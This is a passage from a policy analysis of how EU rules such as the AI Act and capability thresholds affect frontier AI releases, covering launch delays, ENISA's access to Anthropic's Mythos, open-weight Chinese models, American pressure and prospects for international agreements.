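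The study attributes 56 of its 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Models that handled images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than those that handled only text. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model of its time, arrived in the EU 71 days late, although European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day.

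These cases show that companies can realistically launch elsewhere first, but not how they would react to a risk threshold. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

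By then the companies were keeping some of their most powerful models for selected organisations, and European officials had to negotiate for access. OpenAI gave the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic took much longer to give it access to Mythos, which it had previewed in April.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but the two sides then argued over the terms for months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic told the Commission that it also needed the American government's permission. The export-control order of 12 June then cut ENISA off. Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their preview access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos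 still have access after US order* (2026).

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

The Commission had been able to demand access to models since 2 August, yet its spokesman credited the September agreement to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The new powers may have helped, but they apply to models on the EU market and probably don't cover a model that a company offers only to a few partners elsewhere. The Commission also cannot use them to cancel an American order. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its access was not a test of whether the model met a legal limit.

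### Internal use, downloadable weights and Chinese developers

A company can obey a limit on releasing a model and still use that model internally. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points to this finding and argues that the AI Act may cover such models, although the Act's research exemption leaves this in dispute.

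Even if the Act does cover them, the Commission has less leverage. A company that never meant to sell a model loses nothing if the Commission bans its sale. The Commission could still impose fines or issue orders about the company's conduct, but a breach inside a company is much harder to discover. The potential gain is also large, because a model that speeds up research helps the company build the next one. In the game, such a company appears to hold its model while collecting much of the reward for releasing it.

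Downloadable models create a different problem, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. By 3 December the model ranked first among open models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

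Moonshot showed some restraint by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. A regulator with a limit of 50% on that test would have stopped the new model even after this reduction.

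The AI Act applies to Chinese developers too. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that the Act's systemic-risk provisions cover any developer that places a model on the European market. The Commission could therefore demand Moonshot's risk assessment or fine the company. Collecting the fine might be difficult if Moonshot had few assets in Europe, and the weights would stay available whether or not it paid.

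China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services set no level of hacking or biological ability at which a developer must stop. They deal mainly with the content of answers, privacy and training data, and they exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public in China. If a public service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

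In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as well as technology already public through open-source releases. These rules could restrict the transfer of a secret model to a foreign buyer, but they would not have recalled Kimi's weights.

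A threshold for the leading companies can still give defenders time to prepare. CEPS estimated in June 2026 that open models matched a new frontier ability after about six months. ENISA spent three of those months waiting for Mythos 5. The six-month estimate may also be too long, since OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 appeared to match the best frontier models.

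The delay might be longer if the leading companies hold a model back, because their rivals cannot train on its answers. OpenUK describes DeepSeek's R1 as partly a product of this kind of copying, known as distillation. This gives the regulator some indirect influence over developers it cannot reach, although it would not stop one that can make the same advance independently.

### American pressure on EU enforcement

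Soares reports that after the Commission announced the €890 million Google fine in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The new AI powers took effect days later. In *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, Help Net Security expected them to add to the existing tension between the Commission and the large American companies.

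There is no clear sign that the threat changed enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month, but by early December it had only asked questions. An outsider cannot tell whether that was due to American pressure, a small staff or the normal pace of EU cases. The Commission would show its independence more clearly if it ordered an American company to restrict an important model.

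American threats can weaken a threshold even if officials ignore them. Suppose the company in the example believes that American pressure will cut its chance of being fined from 20% to 10%. The expected fine then falls to €30 million, and the company has more reason to take the risk. The Commission could correct this belief by acting promptly in a clear case, but it would risk American retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI.

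### Whether a threshold only moves the race elsewhere

A critic could reasonably argue that a European threshold leaves Europeans worse off. The most capable developers are American and Chinese, and they can launch in other countries while they wait for the EU's approval. A criminal in one of those countries can then use the model against a European hospital whose security staff cannot get it. European customers may also turn to a downloadable Chinese model with weaker safeguards, in which case the careful company loses sales to a careless one and the dangerous ability still spreads.

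Companies have already delayed models in Europe, and ENISA waited months for a tool that selected partners were using to find security flaws. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* describes an investor's suggestion that European businesses run Chinese models on their own computers. Markeviciute's (2026) *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, wants policymakers to count delayed access as a drawback when they design AI rules.

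Very few companies can build the most advanced models, and they need large markets, such as the EU with its 450 million people, to pay for them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to fund training and data centres, and that the American market alone might not cover the cost. It adds that this gives Europe only limited leverage. A short delay costs a company little, but the company in the earlier example would lose €240 million a year from one model if it left the EU permanently. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code and kept selling in Europe, which suggests that they find the present duties cheaper than leaving.

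The argument that EU rules can change what companies do is much stronger for safeguards than for a halt. Suppose the EU requires a safeguard that costs €50 million to build, and a company earns €20 million a month from selling its model there. The company recovers the cost in two and a half months. It can then use the same safeguard elsewhere at little extra cost, although it may lose some customers whose harmless requests the safeguard blocks. Security for a model's weights is even harder to limit to one region. A thief can steal any copy, so a European requirement to protect the weights would improve security everywhere the company stores them.

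A halt spreads less easily than a safeguard because the company loses sales in every country for each month it waits. If no safeguard can make a model acceptable, the EU can keep it out of Europe, but the company still earns €60 million a month elsewhere. The EU could probably use access to its market to get common safeguards adopted well beyond its borders, but it could not get a common pause without the United States and, as Chinese developers catch up, China.

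### Agreements with other countries

The most direct remedy is for other countries to adopt the same limits. If countries that supplied three-quarters of the company's profit did so, launching early in the rest would bring in €60 million, compared with €180 million when the EU acts alone. Damage to the company's reputation might then outweigh the gain. The United States matters most, both as a market and because it has legal authority over the developers based there. In June, its export-control order made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide.

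The EU sees an opportunity for talks on global AI rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees Congress as a possible partner but expects slow progress. Trump can still veto a bill, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

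Governments that cannot agree on limits could still recognise each other's tests. The British institute might test a model's hacking ability under a published protocol, and the AI Office could accept the result and spend its time on biological risks. Each government would apply its own limit to the score. Companies would face fewer repeated tests and have less reason to delay a European launch, and the Office's small staff could get more done. EU and American medicines regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections in a similar way.

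Mutual recognition would need strict conditions, because companies would otherwise choose the most lenient tester. Governments would have to agree on how to elicit a model's capabilities, which tools to use and what safety margins to apply, and keep the right to repeat a suspicious test. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the American framework uses classified cyber tests, and a European regulator could hardly base a decision on a result whose method it could not examine or disclose to the company in court.

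The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could prepare such an arrangement. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and Christoph reports that it is working on shared approaches to testing and documentation. The network cannot compel companies, so its standards would affect releases only if members with legal powers applied them, starting most obviously with the EU's AI Office. China is not among the members Christoph names, so even full agreement among them would leave out the Chinese developers of the best downloadable models.

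Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could bring in more of the important governments, because the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. Two are Burnham's calls for disclosure and independent checks. The other two are that people can notice and intervene when AI is going wrong, and that AI serves the public and stays out of criminals' hands. Britain is also offering its institute's expertise to other countries.

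These aims are sensible, but none of them is a threshold. The proposal specifies no capability that would require a halt and no penalty for a company that ignores it. The British institute is due to publish technical standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and these could supply some of the missing detail. For example, the governments could agree on a list of dangerous abilities, a common test for each, and a duty to tell one another when a model passes one. Companies would also hold back more readily if quick reporting let them see what the others were doing.

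Reaching even that agreement will be difficult. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block it, and a declaration by its leaders would not be legally binding. Each government would still have to pass its own law, with penalties large enough to change what companies do. The organisations behind November's open letter to EU leaders also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, but the board would depend on the same national laws.

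The timetable is slow for technology that changes every few months. The Manchester summit will take place on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If open models stay about six months behind the leading ones, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best well before the summit. The EU and Britain could use the intervening year, without needing American or Chinese consent, to agree on a common test and try it on a model already on sale.
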